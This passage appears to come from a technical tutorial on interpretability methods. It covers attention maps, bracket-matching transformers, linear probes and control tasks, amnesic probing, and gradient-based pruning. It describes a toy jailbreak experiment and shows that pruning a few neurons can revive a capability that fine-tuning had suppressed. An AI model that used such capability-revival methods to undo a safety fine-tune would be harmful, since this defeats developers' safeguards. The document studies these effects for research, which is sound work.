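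$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The subscript $a$ marks the new model and $b$ the original. KL is another measure of the difference between sets of attention weights, and a larger $\lambda$ rewards the new model more for attending differently. Because one set of parameters now had to work for every text, very different attention was harder to reach without changing the predictions, but often still possible. On the longer film reviews, one such model had an average JSD of 0.615 from the original and an F1 score of 0.905, against the original's 0.902.

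Their last test checked whether the weights contain useful information about words. They trained a small network that sees each word in isolation and combines the words using weights from another source. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Longer film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
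| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every task except anaemia, the original LSTM's attention weights helped more than those of the model trained to attend differently. Ordinary attention therefore tends to pick out words that are useful for the task. But a word can be useful for a task even if a particular model relies on something else, so this test can't show why the LSTM gave its answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that their results should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one true account of a model's decision. Jain and Wallace's warning still applies to claims about where a capability is located, because those claims need to be true of the model itself.

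These numbers don't apply to transformers, however. In these LSTMs, attention sits directly before the output, so changing it tests nearly everything after it. A transformer has many heads in many layers, and its residual stream also carries information past them, so a head's contribution can go unused in more ways.

### Matching brackets without readable attention

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) provide evidence from transformers in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They call a method "myopic" if it examines one part of a model in isolation. They used Dyck languages, which consist of correctly matched brackets of several types. For example, `[()]` is valid but `([)]` is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model must know the type of the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

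A programmer would match brackets with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its closing bracket appears. A readable attention pattern would look similar, with each position attending to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had reported such patterns in trained transformers, and Wen and colleagues asked whether a model that solves the task must have them.

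Their first theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. Depth is the number of brackets still open at that point, and it has a fixed maximum. Let $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ be the first layer's outputs for a matching pair, and let $x$ and $y$ be its outputs for any two closing brackets. If the model predicts optimally on strings of every length, its second layer must satisfy a balance condition:

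$$(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}})^\top\, W_K^\top W_Q\, (x - y) = 0$$

The matrices $W_K$ and $W_Q$ produce keys and queries, so the product $W_K^\top W_Q$ turns two vectors into an attention score. The equation requires the difference between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner to be the same whichever closing bracket attends to them. This constrains differences between scores but leaves the overall attention pattern largely unrestricted.

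The proof starts from the fact that a matched pair of brackets should not affect later predictions. Suppose we insert the same matched pair into a string repeatedly. If the two brackets' contributions to the second layer don't cancel, their total grows until it outweighs everything else, including the information about which bracket is still open, and the model can't predict the next bracket correctly. In a perfect model the contributions must therefore cancel, which gives the balance condition. This direction of the proof assumes that every bracket makes a nonzero contribution and that the normalization step after attention has no minimum scale.

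Conversely, Wen and colleagues show that a model satisfying the condition can solve the task if the first layer keeps the different brackets sufficiently distinct and the second layer has a large enough MLP. Uniform attention satisfies the condition because all its scores are equal, so a model can match brackets perfectly while attending equally to every earlier position. The value vectors of matching brackets cancel out, leaving a sum over the brackets that are still open, and the MLP computes from this sum which one to close. Wen and colleagues also trained models with uniform attention, which reached over 99% accuracy even though their attention maps contain no information about brackets.

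A second theorem covers imperfect models. If a model's loss on strings of length $N$ is low enough, the effect of a matched pair relative to the model's other signals is at most proportional to $1/N$. But the loss must be extremely low. With two bracket types and an even chance of opening or closing, the permitted loss is proportional to $(1/16)^N$, a factor below $10^{-48}$ for a string of 40 brackets. The theorem therefore barely constrains ordinary trained models, and the case that they lack readable patterns depends on the experiments.

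Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings shorter than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy at predicting closing brackets, but most did not have the stack-like pattern in their attention maps. To measure how much the maps varied, the team trained each design from 40 random starting points and compared the maps on the same string by summing the squared differences between their entries. The average difference between two models was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it. Two random maps differed by 2.85 on average, so learning the same task made the models' maps only slightly more alike.

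In one design that forced the first layer to output only type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. The first theorem proves that many patterns are possible for this kind of model, but training with these settings kept producing similar ones. Other choices of learning rate or first-layer output led to different patterns, most of which were still not stack-like. How much the patterns vary in practice therefore depends on the design.

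The models had not fully learned the rule either, since their accuracy fell on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Models that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse on these strings. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty whenever putting matched brackets in front of a string changed the model's output, which reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. Balance, which depends on scores and values together, was a better guide to whether a model had learned the general rule than a readable map would have been.

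Wen and colleagues' third theorem concerns single weight matrices. They prove that any transformer with $L$ layers and suitably bounded weights can almost always be closely approximated by setting some weights to zero in a sufficiently wide random transformer with $4L$ layers. Half of the larger model's layers compute the approximation. The other half, which can be at any depth, are idle and pass their input along almost unchanged. Two models can therefore compute different functions and still share an identical matrix, because that matrix may lie in an idle layer of both.

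The proof by Wen and colleagues rules out any general method for identifying what a transformer does from one matrix alone. It doesn't show that this problem is common in trained models, since it constructs its examples from random networks. It also doesn't apply to research that traces how several components work together, which Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict.

### Turning a map into evidence

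The first check is to plot attention maps for several inputs. On the string *bacb*, a head that attends to a's and a head that always attends to the second position would produce similar rows. Moving the *a* would distinguish the two. Jain and colleagues repeated their main comparisons on three strings, which helps rule out such a coincidence but is a small sample for a claim about every string.

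Random seeds matter when the claim is about more than one model. One readable attention map is poor evidence that transformers trained on brackets learn stack-like attention, as Wen and colleagues showed with 40 training runs. A claim about how one model works doesn't require other models to work the same way.

Researchers can also replace each weight with the size of the vector that the position contributes:

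$$\lVert A_{t,t'}\, W_O\, v_{t'} \rVert$$

A norm-weighted map multiplies each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector, which corrects for positions with large weights and short values. It is especially useful for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but supply little information. A head's weights must sum to one even when no token has useful information, and in many large language models the weight then goes to the first token of the text, whatever it is. An ordinary map can make this token look central to the task, while a norm-weighted map usually shows that it contributes little.

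Norm-weighted maps are a better guide than attention weights alone, but they can still mislead because the size of a contribution doesn't measure its effect. In the compiled counter, the a's would disappear from the map because their values are zero, even though they determine the answer. In a perfect bracket-matching model, a matched pair could show two large contributions that cancel.

To measure a head's effect on the output, researchers have to change what the head does. In the original counter, they could stop the second position from attending to *a*'s. That position would then attend only to the start token, and the model should answer 0 for every string. With the same block, a fine-tuned model that counts *a*'s and adds one should answer 1. As a control, blocking attention to another letter, such as *c*, should not change either model's usual answer.

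The model that attends to both a's and b's would be harder to test this way, because blocking the a's would also increase the attention weights on the b's and the start token. The answer might therefore change even if the model didn't use the number of a's. A better test would keep the attention weights fixed and replace only what the head reads from the a's, then separately change the weights, to see which change affects the answer.

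## Training linear probes on internal activations

Linear probes give more direct evidence of what a model has computed than attention maps do. If a fine-tuned model gives the wrong number of a's, researchers can train a probe to check whether the right number is still present in its activations.

### Training and testing a probe

Researchers first freeze the model, so that training the probe can't change it. They run many inputs through the model and record its activations at one layer and one position, along with the correct label for each input. Then they train a linear classifier to predict the label:

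$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the recorded vector. The matrix $W$ has a row of weights for each label, and $b$ adds a constant to each label's score, or logit. The probe predicts the label with the highest logit. The researchers measure its accuracy on new inputs, then repeat the process at other layers to see where the information appears or disappears.

For the grammar model, Jain and colleagues trained a separate probe on the residual stream after each of the six blocks. They trained each probe for 4,000 steps on strings sampled from the grammar, with every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible answer. Each probe's input was the stream at what they call the answer token. This is presumably the position where the model predicts the answer, because if the answer were already in the input there, the probe could copy it.

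The probes for the story model used activations averaged over the last 10 tokens of a story. A story can have several features at once, such as a twist and a bad ending, so the team trained a separate yes/no probe for each feature.

### Reading a count from one direction

A probe for counts has a separate row of weights for every number, but the model doesn't need a separate signal for each. Suppose that the count is stored along a single direction $u$ in the residual stream, so that $u \cdot h = x$, where $x$ is the number of a's. The probe can use $k$ times $u$ as its row for the number $k$, and $-k^2/2$ as the constant. The logit for $k$ is then:

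$$z_k = kx - \frac{k^2}{2} = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{(x-k)^2}{2}$$

The term $x^2/2$ is the same for every $k$, so the largest logit belongs to the whole number nearest to $x$. If the stream contains a slightly noisy value of 2.9, the logits for 2, 3 and 4 are 3.8, 4.2 and 3.6, and the probe outputs 3.

The probe here only rounds a number to the nearest integer. But a network can produce such a number without having learned anything.

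### What an untrained network already provides

The weights of a new transformer are small random numbers, so its attention scores are close to zero and each position attends almost equally to all the positions it can see. If a head attends equally to all $T$ letters of a string, and we ignore information about position, its output is:

$$o = \frac{n_a}{T} v_a + \frac{n_b}{T} v_b + \frac{n_c}{T} v_c$$

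Here $n_a$, $n_b$ and $n_c$ are the counts of each letter, and $v_a$, $v_b$ and $v_c$ are the vectors that the head adds for them. Three random vectors in a 192-dimensional stream are almost certainly linearly independent, so some vector $u$ has a dot product of 1 with $v_a$ and 0 with the other two. The output's dot product with $u$ is then $n_a/T$. If every string has the same length, a probe only needs to multiply this by $T$ to get the number of a's.

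A probe could find a count in a network that has never been trained to count. Researchers therefore need to run the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture, because only accuracy above that baseline is evidence of learning.

Jain and colleagues report no such control for their counting probes. Their baseline, the pretrained model, shows what accuracy to expect if the skill is intact but not if it is missing. Their task is harder than the one above because it requires counting the a's in the last 40 positions of a 250-letter string, and an average over the whole string gives only a rough estimate of that count. An untrained network would probably do worse than the pretrained model, but we can't tell how much worse without testing one.

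The probes for the number of b's provide some indirect evidence that averaging alone doesn't explain the results. An untrained network would treat a's and b's alike, so if averaging were the whole explanation, the count of b's should have been as easy to read as the count of a's. But the probes for b's did poorly in models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining and were fine-tuned at the lowest learning rate. This argument isn't conclusive, because pretraining may have removed information about b's that an untrained network would contain.

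Changing the length of the strings would also test the averaging explanation. A 250-letter string with 80 a's and a 125-letter string with 40 a's both give an average of 0.32, so a probe that learned to multiply the average by 250 would answer 80 for both. This test introduces distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training and test inputs. A probe can score perfectly on new strings of the usual length and still be reading something other than the count.

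### Probes of the fine-tuned models

Jain and colleagues tested their probes on strings without the link between the two counts. In most of the fine-tuned models, the probes could still decode the number of a's, and their accuracy changed from block to block much as it did in the pretrained model. Accuracy dropped at a learning rate of 0.00001 but not at 0.000001, and only in models for which counting a's was weakly relevant because they had rarely counted b's in pretraining. A rate of 0.0001 also reduced accuracy, mostly in those same models. The team published these results as graphs without exact figures.

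The models' answers can differ greatly from the probe results. One model with the 0.1% prior, fine-tuned at the lowest rate on strings that all had the link, gave the right number of a's for only 2.3% of test strings without the link. The probe results indicate that its activations still encoded the number.

The number of a's was also easier to decode when more of the fine-tuning strings had the link. This makes sense if the model learned to count a's and add one, since it would still have to count them. But in that case, a probe at the last block is nearly certain to succeed. The model computes its answer with a linear layer, so if the answer is always one more than the number of a's, a probe can copy that layer and shift every label down by one, although a final rescaling step complicates this slightly. The same probe would work if fine-tuning had instead changed the counter to start from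 one, with no separate step that adds one.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses a small example to show that a probe can outperform the model's answers even if the model hasn't discarded the information on the way to its output. Let the correct label $Z$ be 0 or 1, let the final state contain $Z$ exactly, and let the two logits be $0$ and $Z - 2$. The second logit is always negative, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever $Z = 1$. A probe on the state is right every time, but the logits also contain $Z$, because the second logit is $-2$ when $Z = 0$ and $-1$ when $Z = 1$.

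The probes provide stronger evidence when the model's answers contain little information about the a's. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer with the number of b's when asked to count a's. Probes could still decode the number of a's in most of these models, and probe accuracy dropped in the same conditions as before.

They also built a simple version of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it not to do. The model learned three tokens for "count". One could request any letter, while the other two only requested a's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's using the general token. When they used that token to request a's, the model failed, but a probe could still recover the number of a's around the middle layers. With the other two tokens, the model still answered perfectly as long as it had counted b's often enough in pretraining, which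 confirms that the skill survived.

The story experiments had a better control, the model pretrained without any twist stories. Probe accuracy for twists in the fine-tuned models fell between the control's and the original model's. It stayed close to the original model's at the lower learning rate with every fine-tuning method, and was slightly lower at the higher rate. Probes for foreshadowing, moral values and bad endings gave almost the same results in every model, so the control wasn't worse at representing stories in general.

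These results show that the fine-tuned models still represent something that distinguishes stories with twists. Jain and colleagues call this the capability of identifying twists and consider it necessary for modelling such stories, but a model could recognise a twist without being able to write one. It is also unclear whether the models' input included the instructions preceding each story. If it did, the probes could have detected the word "Twist" there.

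Jain and colleagues' definition of a capability requires a linear readout of the correct answer at some layer. A successful probe automatically meets part of this definition, so it isn't independent evidence that the definition captures what we mean by a capability. On strings of a fixed length, an untrained network that averages its inputs could qualify as able to count under this definition.

### How much of the work the probe does

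A probe is itself a trained model and may learn the task from its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set. If "dog" gets label 17, every occurrence of "dog" has that label, whatever the sentence. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can only learn them by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

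$$\text{Selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{task}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, probes with nearly the same accuracy differed greatly in selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
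| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP memorised most of the random labels, so its accuracy on parts of speech is poor evidence about ELMo. It also often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", while the linear probe usually gave the correct singular label. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP found separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, and combined them itself.

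Selectivity also distinguished ELMo's second layer from an untrained network more clearly than accuracy did. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.6% accuracy on the second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word embeddings, a gap that by itself would suggest the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. The probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. It had more trouble identifying individual words in the second layer, so it probably relied more on what ELMo had learned about grammar.

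*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. It tested a method that prompts a language model to do the labelling. The method scored 74.48% on random labels for parts of speech, about 20 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test had suggested the opposite. If a label depends only on the word, it can be predicted from any representation that identifies the word, even if the label was chosen at random. Low selectivity can therefore reflect how easily a representation reveals word identity as well as how much a probe can memorise.

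The right control depends on what else could explain a probe's accuracy. For the counter, randomly renaming the numbers, so that 3 becomes 17, would be useless because the probe could just reorder the rows of $W$. Giving each string a random label would be little better, because no probe could predict the labels of new strings, so every probe would look selective. The main risk for the counter is that the count is easy to extract from the input, and probing the untrained network tests for that.

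Recent studies design controls for specific shortcuts that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. States from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they were detecting more than position. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

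Researchers can also measure how quickly a probe learns. Hewitt and Liang found that training on fewer sentences made their part-of-speech probes more selective, because learning the real pattern took fewer examples than memorising random labels. Voita and Titov (2020) developed a measure based on description length. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) summarises it as a measure of how much a representation helps, rather than whether a probe can fit the labels at all.

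Imagine that two people both have the activations but only one has the labels, and she wants to send them using as few bits as possible. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without any help from a probe, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next batch. They repeat this until she has sent everything:

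$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $S$ is the number of batches, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of batch $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on those labels. The $y$'s and $h$'s are the labels and activations in the next batch. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, sending that label takes one bit. At a probability of 0.93, it takes about 0.1 bits.

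Encoding 1,000 yes/no labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. Suppose probes are trained on two representations, and with each probe the first 100 labels need one bit each. If the first probe then learns the property immediately and each remaining label needs 0.1 bits, the total is 190 bits. If the second probe needs 0.8 bits for each of the next 400 labels and 0.1 for each of the rest, the total is 470. Both probes may end up with the same accuracy, but the first representation made the property much easier to learn. An untrained network is still a useful comparison, since a property can also be easy to learn from a simple average of the inputs.

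### Properties that go together

Even a simple probe may detect a different property from the one researchers meant to test. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of grammatical categories. Many words almost always belong to the same category, so a probe can predict the category by identifying the word, even if the model doesn't represent grammar separately.

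The letter counts pose a similar problem. If every string has one more b than a, we can't tell which of the two counts a probe is reading. Jain and colleagues avoided this by testing on strings where the two counts weren't linked in this way. Some dependence remains, because the numbers of a's, b's and c's in the last 40 positions must add up to 40. If the letters were independent and equally common, the counts of a's and b's would have a correlation of $-0.5$. That is too weak for a probe to get the exact number of a's from the number of b's alone, but it could calculate that number if the model represented the counts of both b's and c's.

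Shen and colleagues also warn against using probe accuracy to compare how important different properties are. In wav2vec2, a speech model, their probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. This doesn't mean that the speaker's identity is more important, because the tasks differ in labels and difficulty, and even a small signal can be easy to decode.

Their alternative, an encoding probe, works in the opposite direction. It uses known properties of the input to predict the activations, and its error is the share of the variation in the activations that it fails to explain:

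$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

$SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total variation and $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the variation the prediction leaves unexplained. The researchers remove one set of properties at a time and retrain the probe. If removing grammatical categories increases the error while word identity is still available, the categories explain something about the activations that word identity doesn't. Shen and colleagues found that grammar and word meaning each contributed independently in this way.

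For the counter, researchers could predict the activations from the counts of any two of the letters a, b and c, then remove each count in turn. They would leave out the third because the other two determine it. Shen and colleagues stress that their method is observational, so it can't establish whether the model uses a property to produce its answer.

### Testing whether the model uses the information

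*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines use in terms of an intervention. A model doesn't use a property $M$ if changing its value leaves the output unchanged:

$$P\big(f(O) \mid do(M = m_1)\big) = P\big(f(O) \mid do(M = m_2)\big)$$

Here $f(O)$ is the model's output for input $O$, and $do$ means that the researchers set the value themselves. Even if this holds for every pair of values, a probe may still decode $M$ perfectly.

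Unused information is common enough to matter in practice. Ravichander and colleagues, whose results Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) summarise in *Amnesic Probing*, found that models encode linguistic properties that they don't need for their task. Elazar and colleagues developed a way to test for use by removing the information a probe relies on. They start with a linear probe whose weight matrix is $W$, then project the activations onto the directions that $W$ ignores:

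$$h' = Ph, \qquad WP = 0$$

With a single direction $u$ of length 1, this subtracts the part of the activation along $u$, giving $h' = h - (u \cdot h)u$. Other directions may still carry the same information, so they train another probe on what is left and remove its directions too. They stop when a new probe does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they run the rest of the model on the altered activations.

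They applied this to the final layer of BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before the change, in a setting where the words were visible in its input. The table shows its accuracy after they removed each property, and after they removed the same number of random directions:

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
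|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify the starts and ends of phrases far better than chance, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy much more than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing them took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random reduced accuracy almost as much.

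Removing a property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels again and retrained its output layer. For broad parts of speech, accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the missing labels could account for the damage. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that the projection had also removed other useful information.

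The results also depend on the setting. BERT's accuracy on the phrase data was 57.7% when the researchers hid the words, as in its training. Removing information about phrase ends lowered this to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it makes it too broad to conclude that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries. BERT may also use them in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one.

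The same method could test the counter. In a model that counts a's and adds one, removing the count of a's from the activations should make the answer almost the same for every string. In a model that has learned to count b's, the number of a's may still be decodable, but removing it should barely change the answers. Removing a random direction would be the control in both cases.

Even when a model uses a property, probes may decode it in many places where changing it has no effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an example from Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. A probe on the full activations could distinguish spatial navigation problems from logic problems almost perfectly at every layer, but the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5. A probe limited to one direction was perfect at layer 5, but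 it also did well across layers 0 to 15, so its accuracy did not single out layer 5. The two kinds of problem use different words, so it isn't surprising that a probe can tell them apart at every layer.

A probe's weights don't identify the components the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues found more of those components when they considered how active each one was as well as its probe weight, but they still had to intervene on them to check whether the model used them.

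### When a probe fails

A linear probe can also miss information that is present. Suppose that $x$, the number of a's, is stored along one direction and takes each value from 0 to 9 equally often. The parity of the count (odd or even) follows from $x$, but a linear yes/no probe can only split this direction at one point, which classifies at most 60% of cases correctly. An MLP could use several cut-offs and classify them all correctly.

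This also happens with real properties of language. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes research in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentences' grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Hewitt and Liang found something similar with ELMo, where an MLP probe identified which word another word depends on with 92.3% accuracy, against 89.0% for a simpler bilinear probe. But the MLP was much less selective, so some of its advantage may have come from the probe itself rather than from ELMo's representations.

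When a linear probe does no better than chance, the model may still be using the information, because later MLPs can use information that a linear probe can't decode. Elazar and colleagues write that the model can't be using it, which is reasonable when only a linear output step remains. The middle layers of Huang and Chang's counting vision transformer show that weak decodability, at least, doesn't rule out an effect on the answer.

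Jain and colleagues' probes lost accuracy in the weakly relevant models at higher learning rates. Fine-tuning may have deleted part of the ability to count a's, left the count in a form that a linear probe can't read, or moved it to a position other than the one where the answer appears.

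## Pruning weights to bring back a hidden capability

A probe can show that a fine-tuned model still contains the number of a's, but the probe is an extra part that researchers train. Pruning can test whether the model can still output that number on its own. If fine-tuning left the old counter in place and added a small wrapper on top, deleting the wrapper should make the model count a's again without further training.

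In the simplest case, the fine-tuned model would output $n_a + s$, where $n_a$ is the number of a's and $s$ is a single weight equal to 1. Setting $s$ to zero would bring back the old answer. But the grammar model has about 3 million weights, and researchers don't know in advance which ones make up the wrapper, so they need a way to rank them.

### Predicting the effect of a deletion

Let $L$ be the loss on the pretraining task, which is higher when the model counts a's badly. For a weight $w$, the gradient $g$ is the slope of the loss, so a tiny change $\delta$ in the weight changes the loss by about $g\delta$. Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-w$. If the slope stayed the same all the way to zero, the effect on the loss would be:

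$$L(w = 0) - L(w) \approx -gw$$

The loss should therefore fall if $gw$ is positive and rise if it is negative. *A Gradient Flow Framework For Analyzing Network Pruning* (Lubana and Dick, 2020) gives this formula for a group of weights, summing $gw$ over the group. The fine-tuning study by Jain and colleagues uses the same score.

Here are three invented weights:

| Weight | Gradient | Product | Predicted change in loss |
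|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

To revive the old capability, we would delete the first weight, which should lower the loss by 0.6. Most pruning research aims instead to make a model smaller without changing what it does. For that purpose, Lubana and Dick score each weight by the absolute value $|gw|$ and remove the lowest-scoring weights, so the third weight would go first.

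Some compression methods omit $gw$. *MoreauPruner* (2024) explains that this relies on the assumption that the model has finished training on the data, so its gradients are close to zero. That assumption fails here because the model has since trained on a different task. Its loss on the old task is high, and the gradients can be large.

### Where the prediction goes wrong

The slope rarely stays the same all the way to zero. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) gives a more accurate formula with a second-order term:

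$$L(w = 0) - L(w) \approx -gw + \frac{1}{2}Hw^2$$

Here $H$ is the second derivative of the loss, which measures how quickly the slope changes. If $H$ is 20 for the first weight in the table, the extra term is $\frac{1}{2} \times 20 \times 0.3^2 = 0.9$. The predicted change is then $-0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3$, so deleting the weight would raise the loss. Reducing the weight to 0.2, where the slope reaches zero, would lower the loss by 0.1. Any further reduction would raise the loss again.

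This error can even make the score choose the counter over the wrapper. Suppose that a model outputs $c\,n_a + s$, where $c$ and $s$ are both 1, and that the loss is the squared error. For a string with three a's, the model answers 4 and the loss is 1. The two weights compare as follows:

| Deleted weight | $gw$ | First-order prediction | Second-order term | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
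| $s$ (adds one) | 2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| $c$ (counts a's) | 6 | −6 | +9 | +3 |

The counter gets the higher score because the answer is too high, and reducing either weight would bring it down. But deleting the counter leaves an answer of 1, which is further from 3 than the original answer. Jain and colleagues use cross-entropy, a different loss, so this example doesn't show how often the problem occurs in their models. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reports that a squared version of the first-order score agreed well with the true importance of neurons in a range of networks. Even so, the score is only a guide to what to delete, and the evidence for a hidden capability is the model's accuracy after the deletion.

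### The procedure

Jain and colleagues prune the fine-tuned model in a single step:

1. Give the model strings and ask it to count the a's.
2. Calculate the loss by comparing its answers with the correct counts.
3. Calculate the gradient of this loss for every weight, but leave the weights unchanged.
4. Multiply each weight by its gradient.
5. Set the $K$ weights with the largest products to zero.

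They then measure how well the pruned model counts a's and b's. They calculate the scores only once, so the scores don't account for interactions between the deleted weights. For example, two weights may cancel each other out, in which case deleting one has a very different effect from deleting both.

Pruning removes individual weights from the compiled model and whole neurons from the grammar models. Here a neuron means a row of a weight matrix, which normally holds all the weights that feed into one output number. A neuron's score is the sum of the products for its weights. If the three weights in the first table formed a row, its score would be $0.6 - 0.45 - 0.1 = 0.05$. The row would rank low despite containing a promising weight, so pruning whole neurons can miss a wrapper that takes up only part of a row.

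### What pruning restored

Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's in grammar models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining and were fine-tuned at a low learning rate. It also lowered their accuracy at counting b's. A row that reads from the residual stream has 192 weights, so 15 such rows contain 2,880, or about 0.1% of the model's weights.

Revival also depended on the fine-tuning data. At the highest learning rate, 0.0001, it occurred only when every string had one more b than a. At 0.00001 it also occurred when only some strings had this pattern, and at 0.000001 it occurred even when none did. In the last case, the deleted neurons can't simply have been adding one to the count of a's, because that would have given wrong answers throughout fine-tuning. They may have been steering the model towards b's in some other way. Jain and colleagues call all of these mechanisms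 wrappers, not just the add-one shortcut. They report similar results for finding a letter's sixth occurrence.

In the compiled model, an even smaller change, deleting a single weight, raised accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points, but only when the fine-tuning data had the link. Jain and colleagues found a wrapper that pruning could remove at two learning rates, but not at the highest, 0.1. At those two rates, the models trained entirely on linked strings had counted a's correctly on just 4.2% and 10.3% of unlinked test strings before pruning, so a gain of 60 points would bring either model to at least 64%.

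Jain and colleagues plotted the compiled model's answers after deleting the weight, to check that its higher score didn't come from always giving the most common count. The model still gave many different numbers. A constant answer could hardly have produced such a large gain anyway, because in a string of 45 letters drawn evenly from nine, the most common number of a's is 5, which occurs only about 19% of the time. The plot rules out this explanation, but it can't show that the deleted weight was a wrapper.

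The fall in accuracy at counting b's is also weaker evidence in the compiled model than in the grammar models. The compiled model isn't told which letter to count and gives one number per string, so whenever it correctly counts the a's in a string with a different number of b's, it must get the b's wrong. A grammar model is told which letter to count, so it could in principle get both right. If it gets worse at counting b's when asked to count them, the deleted neurons were probably helping with that task.

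Setting a weight to zero also has a different effect in the two kinds of model. Most weights in the compiled model started at or near zero, so deleting one that grew during fine-tuning returns it roughly to its original value. In the grammar models, the original weights were not zero, so deleting a row removes what it did before fine-tuning as well as what fine-tuning changed. This makes it more surprising that the old skill returned.

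### Copying weights between models

In their appendix, Jain and colleagues also say they analyze "grafting" in the compiled model, but they don't define the term there. The accompanying graph appears to compare the unpruned model only with versions that each lack one of four weights.

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, use grafting to mean copying a small set of fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model:

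$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The mask $\gamma$ is 1 for each weight to copy and 0 for the rest. If the grafted model performs the new task, the copied changes are enough to produce the new behaviour.

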